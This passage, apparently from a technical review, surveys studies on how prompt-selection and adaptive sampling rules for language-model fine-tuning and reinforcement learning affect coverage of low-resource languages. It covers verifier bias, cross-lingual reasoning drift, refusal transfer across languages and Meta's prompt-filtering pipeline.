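Pandia and colleagues then built a selection method from the same idea. It sorts the data into as many clusters as there are examples to select, then picks one example at random from each cluster. On the three question sets, the method did about as well as random selection. They also tried it on 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 training mixture, which covers many kinds of task. The table shows the results for OLMo 2 7B on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBH (difficult reasoning problems) and HumanEval (short Python programs).

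| Test | Share of data used | Random | Coverage | Highest perplexity | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1% | 60.9 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | 5% | 61.2 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | 25% | 61.7 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| BBH | 1% | 47.4 | 48.6 | 11.5 | 48.5 |
| BBH | 5% | 48.8 | 48.8 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| BBH | 25% | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| HumanEval | 1% | 30.8 | 30.5 | 6.5 | 45.9 |
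| HumanEval | 5% | 36.5 | 31.8 | 30.3 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval | 25% | 37.5 | 40.2 | 31.4 | 45.9 |

*Scores in percent for models fine-tuned on part of Tülu 3, from Pandia and colleagues.*

Across 15 comparisons on this mixture, including those with the 10 and 15 percent subsets, coverage beat random selection in 11, tied in one and lost in three, with an average lead of 0.7 points. The paper's conclusion that coverage consistently did best is a little too strong. The clearest result is that choosing the hardest examples can do much worse than random selection when the budget is very small. With 1 percent of the data, choosing by perplexity gave a BBH score about a quarter of random selection's.

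Random selection does well on a single domain because the examples are so similar that almost any few hundred represent the rest. In a mixed dataset, a small random sample can miss whole topics. If 50 of the 50,000 examples are about one topic, a 1 percent sample has about a 60 percent chance of containing none of them. The chance falls to 8 percent for a 5 percent sample and to about half a percent for a 10 percent sample.

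This can't be the whole explanation, because coverage did worse than random on HumanEval with the smallest samples and better with the larger ones. The results may also reflect the extra weight the method gives unusual examples, since a cluster of three examples and a cluster of 300 each supply one. That could help a small language whose prompts spread over many clusters. But if the model barely distinguishes Hausa prompts from one another, they might all land in one cluster and supply a single example.

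Pandia and colleagues also tried taking the most surprising example from each cluster instead of a random one. This did not improve results and sometimes made them worse when the subset was small.

### Useful prompts and varied prompts

Adaptive sampling has a better chance in reinforcement learning, because it avoids using rollouts on zero-variance groups. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, changing only how they chose prompts. They measured separately how many of the sampled prompts were useful, how varied the prompts were, and how well the trained model did on outside tests.

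The paper's own sampler first arranges the problems in a tree, using the model's internal representations, so that similar problems share a branch. To fill each place in the batch, it works down from the trunk. At every fork, it draws a random value for each branch from a distribution that reflects the branch's estimated usefulness and the uncertainty of that estimate, then follows the branch with the highest value. It therefore still visits branches with uncertain estimates. A result on one problem also changes the estimates for the branches above it, which affects how likely the sampler is to choose related problems.

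McKenzie and colleagues compared the full method with uniform sampling, dynamic sampling, a version that used only the tree, and a version that learned from results without the tree. Both the full method and the version without the tree raised the share of useful prompts by roughly 40 percent over uniform sampling. Dynamic sampling reached 100 percent by design, but took much longer. The full method gave rarer types of problem more exposure than the version without the tree, but less than the version that used only the tree.

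No sampler did best on every test. The full method did especially well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions far from the training data, but fell behind on several English mathematics tests. Dynamic sampling did poorly on the science questions and on Chinese mathematics, even though every prompt it used was useful. The Chinese result is the closest these experiments come to showing that a selection rule harms a less-represented language.

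The reason for the poor results is uncertain. McKenzie and colleagues point to the original DAPO code, which fills each batch in order of arrival and skips any useful prompts left over. They say this can disproportionately filter out rare types of problem. But if prompts arrive in random order, each useful prompt is equally likely to be skipped, so a rare type should keep its share on average, though it could lose all its prompts in one pass by chance. The poor results are consistent with this mechanism but don't show that it caused them.

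A further experiment gives better evidence that the choice of prompts matters. McKenzie and colleagues steered their sampler towards training problems that resembled a chosen set of test questions. Targeting one English competition improved results on similar competitions, and targeting the whole collection of tests improved results on Chinese mathematics. The share of useful prompts and the speed of learning on the training set stayed about the same, so a developer who watched only those two figures would have seen no difference between the runs. The gains may be smaller on new questions, because the test questions guided the sampling.

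A preference for middling pass rates may also help more at the start of training than at the end. Baroian and Berger (*Prompt Replay*, 2026) stored prompts with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75 and reused those closest to 0.5, filling up to three quarters of each batch with them. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. Accuracy on six tests rose faster than with ordinary sampling, then leveled off. In two of the three experiments, they ran ordinary sampling for longer, and its accuracy leveled off about two points higher. They suspect that they reused prompts too aggressively. They also warn that a model trained only on such prompts may forget what it has mastered and never reach problems that are still too hard, so they kept fresh prompts in every batch.

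They trained each configuration once, so small differences could be chance. In a side experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a popular model for this kind of research, on the same 32 prompts at every step, and it did at least as well as when they used all 13,000. This is a problem for the whole field, because comparisons on a model that improves with almost any prompts can't show whether one selection rule is better than another.

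### Active selection of preference data

The experiments above mostly concern questions with a right answer. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on requests closer to ordinary alignment training. It used 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The four models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They were trained with an online version of DPO, in which a judge compares responses that the model writes during training.

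Oh and colleagues compared random selection with one form of active selection. The active method first chose the prompts on which the model's responses had the highest entropy, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap between the model's own ratings. They measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. They also used seven standard benchmarks to check whether the model had lost general ability.

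Active selection brought no consistent gain over random selection. The paper's results cover 27 combinations of goal, model and judge, with three runs of each method. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and active selection in 10, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. With GPT-5 as the judge, the largest model won 54.7 percent of comparisons after random selection and 49.0 percent after active selection. Each cycle of selection and training took about 9 seconds with random selection and 181 seconds with active selection.

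Active selection did seem to protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B, from losing accuracy. When the model trained for harmlessness with a safety-focused judge called Beaver, random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9. That is roughly what one complete failure in three runs would produce. Active selection barely changed accuracy. The pattern was the same with a weaker judge.

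However, the protection was not reliable. When Gemma-2B trained on instruction following with a third judge, it lost 9.4 points with active selection and 9.6 with random selection. In another setting, a Llama model lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random.

These failures also show that a high win rate doesn't mean a model's responses are useful. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response to 16 test prompts shrank from about 206 characters to nothing, while the win rate rose above 70 percent. Empty responses to the PIN request and the question about cowpeas are both harmless, but only the PIN request should go unanswered.

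Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so their result doesn't rule out others, such as methods that select for variety. They also note that larger models might behave differently and that they didn't control the topics or difficulty of the prompts. Their results would look the same if the active method had chosen many prompts from a few topics and few from the rest, as long as the gains and losses canceled out.

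Active selection can clearly outperform random selection in other settings. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which pairs of responses to send for reliable labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one base model started at 23.5 percent. After four rounds it reached 34.6 percent with random selection, 39.4 percent with the best existing active method and 43.6 percent with the paper's own method. That method also trains on pairs that the model labels itself and on new questions that it writes, so only part of its lead comes from better selection. The existing active method's lead of almost 5 points over random selection is the fairer comparison. Active selection may help more when reliable labels are scarce and each question has a right answer, but no one has shown that this explains why the two studies disagree.

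### How often hard prompts contribute

All of these studies evaluate a selection rule by its results. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) counted how often different prompts contributed to training, which is much closer to measuring inclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 1,023 mathematics problems using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, and repeated the training five times. In an earlier paper, Chen, He and Zhao had divided the prompts into easy, learnable and "unlearnable" groups. The model sometimes answered prompts in the last group correctly but seemed hardly to improve on them.

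| Group of prompts | Steps per run in which a prompt contributed | Rise in reward per 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.26 | 0.380 |
| Learnable | 3.13 | 0.112 |
| "Unlearnable" | 2.14 | 0.042 |

*Averages from Chakma and colleagues.*

The model improved on the "unlearnable" prompts, but only at about a third of its rate on the learnable group. These prompts also contributed to training less often, because their rollouts were more often all wrong. An obvious explanation for the slower improvement is that the model had so few chances to learn from them.

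Chakma and colleagues reject the simple version of this explanation. Each of the 156 prompts they examined contributed in at least one of the five runs, and 35 of them contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt but still improved slowly. On average, the "unlearnable" prompts had about two thirds as many contributing steps as the learnable ones but improved only 38 percent as fast. GRPO's division by the standard deviation didn't shrink their updates either. When hard prompts contributed, their scaling factor was about 17 percent larger than that of easy prompts.

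Fewer chances may still be part of the cause. The correct answers to these prompts might also have taught the model little, for example if it reached them through bad reasoning. Chakma and colleagues couldn't check this because they hadn't saved the responses. If the same holds for a language the model handles poorly, drawing prompts in that language more often would help less than the selection formulas suggest, and better example answers might help more. However, they studied a very small model's trouble with mathematics, which is only a rough guide to why a large model struggles with Hausa.

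The study also casts doubt on the difficulty labels that many samplers depend on. Chakma and colleagues called a prompt hard if the model solved it at most 10 percent of the time. They estimated that if the same model were evaluated twice with eight rollouts per prompt, only 63 percent of the prompts labeled hard by at least one evaluation would be labeled hard by both. With 16 rollouts, the figure was 73 percent, and reaching 90 percent would take about 242. Of 218 prompts set aside because they never earned a reward in at least one training run, the model solved 116 at least once in a later set of 128 attempts.

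A filter that removes hard prompts after eight attempts would therefore remove many of them by chance, especially in languages with many prompts near the cutoff. These errors may not show up in a model's overall score. Chakma and colleagues compared a rule that removed 5 percent of the usable training signal with one that removed 28 percent, and the resulting models differed in accuracy by less than one point. They caution that the experiment was too small to show that the two rules are equally good.

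### Which mathematics prompts get skipped

*Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the prompts its sampler repeatedly skipped. The sampler first favors prompts whose recent rollouts had mixed results, then computes the entropy of each remaining prompt under the current model and discards the half with the lowest entropy.

It often skipped easy prompts, such as finding log₅ 625 or working out how long a squirrel moving at 4 miles per hour takes to travel one mile. It also often skipped hard ones, such as puzzles about 1,000 people spreading through a row of rooms and a gardener who has forgotten where he planted three kinds of radish. It often selected moderately difficult algebra problems, such as finding the smallest possible size of a complex number that satisfies an equation. The second stage also removed some fairly easy problems that the first had let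 through, such as counting the divisors of 2002.

The published lists have about five examples each, too few to show whether the sampler generally avoids word problems. They do show that a rule based only on results and entropy can unintentionally favor a certain kind of question. If the model does worse on word problems than on bare equations, the sampler will tend to skip word problems.

Wu and colleagues' method partly protects prompts from permanent exclusion. A new prompt passes the first stage automatically, and part of its later score has a minimum value, so repeated failures never reduce its chance of passing that stage to zero. Under their settings, prompts that the model always gets wrong also stay under consideration much longer than prompts it always gets right. These measures don't guarantee a prompt any rollouts, because it must still pass the second stage.

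In these tests the adaptive sampler used far fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling without lowering average scores. With the adaptive sampler, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 34.4 percent on six mathematics tests after 4.8 million rollouts, compared with 34.1 percent after 11.4 million with dynamic sampling. A filter that chose prompts once, before training, reached 24.5 percent with 5.9 million. That gap of nearly 10 points suggests that fixing the selection in advance can lower scores substantially. Wu and colleagues report similar reductions in rollouts on Qwen2.5-Math models, but the experiment with 32 prompts makes those results harder to interpret.

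### Small groups inside an average

Most of these studies report average scores, and an average can hide a large loss for a small group. Suppose 1 percent of the questions in a test are in Hausa, and a new sampler halves the model's accuracy on them, from 40 to 20 percent. The overall score falls by only 0.2 points, and two runs of the same method often differ by more than that. A gain of 0.3 points on the English questions would make the new sampler look like an improvement.

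Separate scores for each group would solve this only if the tests were large enough. The AIME mathematics competition, which several of these studies use, has 30 questions a year, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. Reliably detecting the difference between a model that scores 40 percent and one that scores 30 percent would take about 360 questions per model, if the models answered different questions. Few small languages have a test of that size for everyday requests, let alone one for each dialect or group of users.

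None of the studies reports results by user group, and the Chinese mathematics tests are the only ones in a language other than English. Their questions have answers that a program can check, so they don't show whether a model gives a farmer useful advice or refuses to help a fraudster.

Random selection is also a limited baseline because it reproduces any imbalance in the prompt pool. Coverage-based selection has the same weakness, since Pandia and colleagues measured coverage against their starting dataset. An adaptive sampler could match both baselines and still serve Hausa speakers badly if the pool contains little Hausa.

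A direct test would run each sampler on the same multilingual pool and record how often it drew prompts in each language and how often those prompts had mixed rewards. It would then evaluate the trained models separately in each language, on both harmful and ordinary requests. Training already produces most of the data on draws and rewards, because every rollout must be scored, so the main extra work would be labeling the prompts by language and building good evaluations.

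## Experiments on training in several languages

Most experiments on selection rules used English prompts. Other researchers have trained models in Japanese, Swahili, Latvian and many other languages, mainly to study rewards and reasoning. They found that rewards can go wrong more often in some languages than in others. Their results also suggest how much Hausa speakers might gain when a model is trained on English prompts, which matters a great deal if a sampler keeps skipping Hausa ones.

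### Correct answers that the verifier rejects

An adaptive sampler gets its pass rates from the verifier, so if the verifier makes more mistakes in one language, the sampler will misjudge the prompts in that language. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, measured these mistakes in English, Japanese and Chinese. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) means training a model against a verifier.

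The simplest verifier, exact matching, accepts an answer only if every character agrees with the stored one. If the stored answer is 18, it rejects 18 in bold type, 18 with a currency sign, and the full-width digits １８ that are common in Japanese and Chinese text. If the stored answer is 30000, it rejects 3万, which is the same number. Zhou and colleagues first tested exact matching on an artificial set of answers with the same kinds of variation in each language. It was wrong about 71 percent of the time in all three languages.

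Zhou and colleagues had three models answer 80 school mathematics problems in each language, eight times each, and scored the answers both by exact matching and by a more careful check that first converts numbers to a standard form. The two methods gave very different results on these model-written answers.

| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
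| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

*Share of correct answers that exact matching rejected, from Zhou and colleagues.*

Qwen3-8B had put angle brackets around the number in 307 of its 308 rejected Japanese answers. The other two models did worst in English, where they tended to add bold type or mathematical markup. The largest errors therefore had little to do with script, and the language with the worst results depended on how the model tended to format its answers. The problem is easy to fix, since ignoring everything except the digits would have made about 95 percent of the rejected Japanese answers acceptable.

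Exact matching never accepted a wrong answer in this test, so the pass rate that a sampler would receive is

apparent pass rate = true pass rate × (1 − share of correct answers rejected)

For Qwen3-8B, a true pass rate of 75 percent appears as 27 percent in Japanese, while a true pass rate of 95 percent appears as 83 percent in English. Many samplers would select a prompt with an apparent pass rate of 27 percent because it looks hard but not impossible.

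Individual prompts can look impossible, though. Suppose the model always solves a certain Japanese problem but adds brackets to 64 percent of its answers at random. The verifier will then reject all eight rollouts only about 3 percent of the time. Most groups will have mixed rewards, so the model will train on the problem and learn to leave out the brackets. If the model formats all its answers to a given problem the same way, the verifier will reject all eight for 64 percent of such problems, and the zero-variance filter will drop them along with the problems the model can't solve. The true figure presumably lies between 3 and 64 percent.

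Zhou and colleagues didn't test this last step with a sampler that drops prompts. Their closest experiment was a five-step training run in one language, in which every group had identical rewards and the model learned nothing. They attribute this to the verifier, but very easy problems would have the same effect. A later run that mixed languages and levels of difficulty produced a training signal in half its steps, but it used a different model, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

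Even with an accurate verifier, judging a problem by the model's most common answer can make it seem harder for the model than it is. On 250 new problems in each language, the Llama model's most common answer was wrong in about 168 of 750 cases, but in 87 of those the model answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. With accurate scoring, those 87 prompts would have mixed rewards and stay in training.

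### Reasoning that drifts into English

A verifier that checks only the final answer does not reward a model for reasoning in the user's language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes an effect called Cross-lingual Collapse. As training proceeds, the model solves more problems but increasingly writes its reasoning in the language that dominated its pretraining, usually English.

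Researchers translated GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into five languages and used GRPO to train three small models on one language at a time. They then counted how many of the words in each model's responses were in the language of the question.

| Training language | OLMo 2 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 76 → 0 (+34.3) | 96 → 94 (+7.4) | 92 → 93 (+1.3) |
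| Japanese | 86 → 2 (+45.4) | 97 → 96 (+6.6) | 97 → 96 (+7.5) |
| Korean | 94 → 14 (+39.9) | 91 → 82 (+14.5) | 97 → 94 (+3.5) |
| Thai | 82 → 1 (+27.2) | 94 → 84 (+16.3) | 87 → 8 (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 76 → 0 (+37.8) | 83 → 0 (+17.1) | 99 → 99 (+4.9) |

*Percentage of words in the question's language before and after training, with the gain in accuracy in points.*

OLMo 2, whose pretraining data was mostly English, switched languages in every language. The other two models stayed in Chinese and Japanese, but Llama switched in Ukrainian and Qwen in Thai. The researchers see more switching in languages with less text. The averages fit this pattern, but Llama mostly stayed in Thai and Qwen stayed in Ukrainian, so the amount of text is only part of the explanation.

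The drift follows from how GRPO assigns credit. Suppose the model generates eight rollouts for a Ukrainian problem, six in Ukrainian and two in English. One of the Ukrainian rollouts is correct, and so are both of the English ones. The update makes these three rollouts more likely and the five incorrect ones, all in Ukrainian, less likely. The next set of rollouts will probably contain more English, and the process repeats.

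This makes it harder to interpret counts of how often a sampler selects each language. A Ukrainian prompt could appear in every batch, get mixed rewards every time and still train the model mainly to write English.

Training on harder problems made the drift worse. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, the Qwen model still wrote 94 percent of its words in Korean. When the training set also included harder problems, the share fell to 14.5 percent, while accuracy rose from 43.1 to 47.5 percent. The Korean share also fell on general-knowledge questions, from 72 to 23 percent. A sampler that moves towards harder prompts as the model improves might therefore speed up the drift, though the experiment changed the dataset, not the sampler.

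In *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) saw the switch in one model but not in another. They counted an answer only if it was correct and the whole response was in the language of the question. After ordinary GRPO training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on hard Chinese mathematics fell from 21.0 to 0.7 percent, but a 3-billion-parameter version's score rose from 13.7 to 17.2 percent.

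Most ways of preventing the language switch reduce accuracy somewhat. For Llama in Ukrainian, limiting the rollouts to likelier words kept about 82 percent of the words in Ukrainian, but accuracy fell from 70.9 to 64.2 percent. Training on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English together gave similar results, with 80 percent of the words in Ukrainian and 63.5 percent accuracy. Adding only Korean didn't help. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the request. The language of the reasoning doesn't matter to a user who only needs a number, but a user who asks how to store cowpeas has to be able to read the advice.

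### Training in one language and testing in another

The largest of these experiments on transfer is in *GRPO Beyond English*, by Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026). For each of nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they trained separate copies in each of 11 languages and one copy in all 11 together. The models trained on puzzles and exercises, such as arithmetic, mazes and small Sudokus, that a program generates in any of the languages.

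Before training, they gave the tasks to a 14-billion-parameter model, larger than any they planned to train, and removed those it failed in all eight attempts. Thirteen kinds of task were too hard, including full-sized Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The same 62 tasks remained for every language, so this filter didn't change the balance between languages. A separate filter for each language could easily have removed more from Swahili than from English.

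They also adjusted the difficulty during training. Every task began at its easiest level and became harder when more than 70 percent of the last 32 rollouts were correct. It could become easier again if fewer than 10 percent were. Most adaptive samplers skip a prompt that the model keeps failing, but this rule gives the model an easier version. That isn't possible for most everyday requests, such as a question about weevils, because they have no adjustable difficulty level.

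| Test language | Trained in the same language | Trained in English only | Trained in all 11 | English-only gain as a share of same-language gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 23.2 | 85% |
| Spanish | 27.5 | 22.7 | 24.2 | 83% |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 75% |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 74% |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 22.6 | 61% |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 54% |

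*Average gain in accuracy over the nine starting models, in percentage points, on new examples of the training tasks. The last column is calculated from Dobler and colleagues' figures.*

Transfer was substantial in every language, but weakest in Swahili and Telugu. Telugu was the best substitute for Swahili prompts, but training on it produced a gain of only 20.5 points in Swahili. French speakers would lose much less if their prompts were left out, since training in Spanish alone came within one point of training in French.

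Training in English was less of a disadvantage on kinds of task that hadn't appeared in training. On these tasks, Swahili performance improved by 5.9 points after English training and 7.4 after Swahili training. For French, English training was as good as French training. Much of the benefit of training in the user's own language therefore seems to come from practicing particular kinds of task in that language. A developer with no Swahili prompts about farming would lose that benefit even if general reasoning carried over well.

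These figures come from models that also got a reward for reasoning in English. Dobler and colleagues trained other copies with a reward for reasoning in the language of the prompt. On the languages used in training, these copies scored 1.3 to 4.1 points lower on average, depending on the model. Scores dropped most in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. The researchers tried this second reward only when at least 2.5 percent of the starting model's responses already used the language, because a reward can't reinforce something the model never does.

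Training in a single language could also make models worse at other tasks. After training in Swahili or Telugu, the Qwen3 models that had already been through alignment training became much worse at some unseen tasks with English content. Qwen3 models also got worse at hard mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter version, for example, scored an average of 15.7 points lower in the language it had trained on and 20.7 points lower in the others. Including English prompts reduced the damage, and training only on English mostly prevented it. Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same training settings throughout, so better tuning might avoid some of these losses.

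### Refusals learned in another language

The mathematics results don't show whether a model that learns to refuse the PIN request in English will also refuse it in another language. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this in 12 European languages. They started from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that other developers had edited internally to remove most refusals. They then used DPO to train the models on harmful requests, each paired with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid.

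| Training mix | Examples | 8B, all languages | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, all languages | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Balanced | 34,668 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| No English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

*Share of harmful requests that got a harmful response, from Krasnodębska and colleagues. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.*

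Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful responses in every language. But in the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, it left 19.8 percent in Slovenian and 13.5 percent in Slovak, while the balanced mix brought both below 1.5 percent. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the balanced mix as the safest for both models, but their figures for the smaller one show the opposite. They also conclude that English-only training isn't enough, which their results support much better for the larger model than for the smaller one.

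The balanced mix also has 12 times as many examples as the English one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more languages from that of more training. Runs that trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples in each, give a fairer comparison. After English training, 6.2 percent of responses in Latvian were harmful, slightly fewer than the 8.1 percent after Latvian training. Transfer was much worse in the other direction, with 35 percent of responses in English harmful after Latvian training.

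Some of the English-trained model's successful replies to Latvian requests weren't in Latvian. It replied in Latvian to only 53 percent of the Latvian requests, compared with 82 percent before training. For Slovak, the share fell from 74 to 23 percent. A refusal in English still stops a fraudster, but an honest user may not understand it. Training on the balanced mix didn't reliably solve this problem. The small model trained that way answered French requests in French only 22 percent of the time, while the larger model almost always used the right language.

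Krasnodębska and colleagues also gave the models ordinary tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5. In the lower-resource languages, the larger model's correctness score fell from 4.15 to 3.48 with English-only training, 3.31 with the balanced mix and 3.71 without English. The balanced mix, which improved safety the most, also lowered correctness the most. Fluency improved with English-only training and the balanced mix but fell when the training left out English.

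For the smaller model, correctness in those languages fell from 2.05 to 1.14 with English-only training and to 1.71 with the balanced mix. Fluency rose to about 2.5 with both mixes but dropped to 1.1 when the training data contained no English. These numbers may be unreliable because the starting model has the same score for fluency and correctness in all six languages, which suggests a copying error, and because the test had only 50 prompts per language.

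The experiment may make transfer look easier than it would be for a new model. Llama had learned to refuse before other developers edited it, and some of that learning may have survived, making refusal easier to restore. All 12 languages are European, so the experiment did not test transfer to a language as distant as Hausa. The training and test requests also covered the same 14 categories of harm.

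### Equal quotas after a difficulty filter

A developer worried about neglecting some languages might give every language the same number of prompts. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) did this in *AdaMame* when they trained two small models to reason in the language of the question, but they first filtered the prompts by difficulty.

Ki and colleagues began with 6,000 mathematics problems in each of French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They first trained the model on worked solutions to these problems. The model then attempted each problem eight times, and they kept the problems it answered correctly one to seven times. They randomly selected 1,000 of these per language for reinforcement learning.

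The final dataset has equal numbers of problems in each language, but the filter may have removed far more from some languages than from others. Suppose each language starts with 6,000 problems, and half of the French ones pass the filter but only a fifth of the Thai ones do. This leaves 3,000 French problems and 1,200 Thai ones, and 1,000 are selected from each group. The filter has discarded 4,800 Thai problems, probably including the ones on which the model most needed help. Among the problems that pass, a Thai problem has an 83 percent chance of selection and a French one has a 33 percent chance.

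These pass rates are invented, because Ki and colleagues report the filter's results only for all five languages combined. In the final set, 54 percent of the problems had just one or two correct answers out of eight, so the filter kept many hard problems. An earlier filter, which checked worked solutions written by another model, kept between 69 and 74 percent in each language, with Thai the highest, but that doesn't show how many Thai problems the trained model could solve. The quotas limit the imbalance, since at least 1,000 of the 6,000 problems must have survived in every language.

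The difficulty filter improved results on average. The smaller model solved 67.9 percent of the test problems at least once in four attempts after training on filtered problems, compared with 59.8 percent after training on the same number of randomly chosen problems. It also answered more consistently in the language of the question. Because these results are averages across languages, the model could still have done worse in one of them.

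A developer could check for this by publishing, for each language, how many prompts entered the filter, how many the filter removed because every answer was wrong, and how many it removed because every answer was right. A language that loses many prompts because every answer was wrong needs easier examples or worked solutions, while one that loses many because every answer was right may need harder prompts.

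### How much transfer makes up for skipped prompts

The best reply to the worry that adaptive sampling neglects some languages is that training in one language can improve a model in others. If English training improves a model's Hausa almost as much as Hausa training would, it matters little that the sampler picks few Hausa prompts. The results support this for related, well-documented languages and for skills that don't depend on local knowledge. But transfer is often poor for languages in which the model starts out weak, and a sampler is most likely to skip these.

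In Ki and colleagues' experiments, improvements transferred unevenly between languages. After training that included Thai but not Telugu or Swahili, their smaller model's accuracy rose from 19 to 68 percent in Thai, from 9 to 25 percent in Telugu and from 3 to 16 percent in Swahili. The larger model's accuracy fell from 78 to 73 percent in Telugu and from 88 to 82 percent in Bengali, although it reasoned in those languages far more often after training. Both stages of training contributed to these changes, so they can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

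A language with a small share of the training prompts may gain little from them. In Dobler and colleagues' mixed run, Swahili supplied about 2,900 of 32,000 prompts, and the gain in Swahili was 3.4 points higher than with English alone. Training entirely in Swahili added 14.9 points. Skipping every Swahili prompt in the mixed run would therefore probably have done little harm. For a language with a tiny share of the pool, adding prompts may matter more than changing the sampler. The mixed run may also have been too hard for Swahili. Its difficulty rule worked by task, so success in stronger languages could have raised the level for all of them.

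Transfer can also make skipped prompts eligible for sampling again, unless a filter has permanently removed them. Fan and colleagues track something close to this during training. They calculate the share of prompts with at least one rollout that scores above its group's average, separately for high-, middle- and low-resource languages, and withdraw hints at each resource level only when its share is high enough. A developer could use the same measure to see when skipped prompts in a neglected language have become eligible again.

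None of these experiments tests knowledge that exists mainly in one language or region. A model can learn from English prompts to give clear, practical advice and then write it in Hausa, but it won't learn from them which storage bags a farmer can buy in Kano or the local name for a pesticide, unless that information was in its pretraining data. Refusing the PIN request is more likely to transfer, because the reason for refusing is the same in every language.

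## What companies report about choosing prompts

The harm from skipping a prompt depends partly on what the pool contained and what earlier filters removed, but companies publish little about either. One of the fullest accounts is *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's March 2026 report on chatbots in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that play characters created by users. It covers 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024.

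Meta's goal was engagement, meaning how many people used the chatbots and how much they used them. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a farmer would get good advice. They are still useful because they show how a company with millions of users turns its traffic into training prompts.

### From user traffic to training prompts

Meta can't train on all of its daily traffic, so it reduces it in three stages. First, automated classifiers and rules remove conversations that raise safety or privacy concerns. If this filter works, it removes the PIN request in any language. The model then has to learn from safety examples that Meta collects separately to refuse such requests, and those examples include a Hausa version of the PIN request only if someone wrote one.

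The second stage removes near-duplicates. A model called DRAMA-1B turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and a clustering procedure thins out prompts that lie near each other. This keeps thousands of versions of the same greeting out of the training set, but it could also remove too many prompts in a small language. If the embedding model handles Hausa poorly, it might place a question about weevils close to one about school fees just because both are in Hausa, and the procedure might discard one as a repeat.

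In the third stage, Meta adjusts the mix by stratified sampling, sorting prompts into groups and drawing a set share from each. At least 10 percent of the sample must be first turns, because the opening reply shapes a user's first impression. No more than 3 percent of the conversations may come from any one character. Meta also adjusts or monitors the mix by locale, language, the user's goal, conversation length and difficulty.

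Adjusting the sample by language directly guards against neglecting any language, but how well it works depends on the target proportions. Meta matches the sample either to the original traffic or to levels set in advance, which it doesn't publish. Matching the original traffic preserves any existing imbalance between languages.

Another criterion may work against languages the model handles poorly. Meta prioritizes prompts of high "quality", which it defines by how well the model understands and responds to them. A clear question in Hausa would therefore count as low quality if the model's Hausa is poor. The difficulty criterion might favor the same question, but Meta doesn't explain how it balances the two.

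Meta filters prompts again when it prepares example answers for supervised fine-tuning. A model writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and Meta keeps the best one only if its score reaches a fixed threshold. This avoids training on bad answers, but it also drops every prompt the model couldn't answer well, unless someone writes an answer by hand.

### Low scores and romantic roleplay

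For reinforcement learning, Meta wanted to focus on prompts the model handled badly. A common shortcut is to choose the prompts with the lowest average reward. Meta found that this method over-represented roleplay and romantic prompts fourfold. The reward model gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations, so the method partly selected for length instead of difficulty.

The team doesn't say how common these prompts were in the original traffic. If they made up 10 percent, quadrupling their share would raise it to 40 percent and reduce the share of all other prompts from 90 percent to 60.

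This is direct evidence from a large product that a selection rule can distort the mix of topics. Average rewards weren't comparable between long and short conversations, which supports the concern that they aren't comparable between languages either. The fixed threshold for example answers has the same weakness, since longer conversations would be less likely to reach it.

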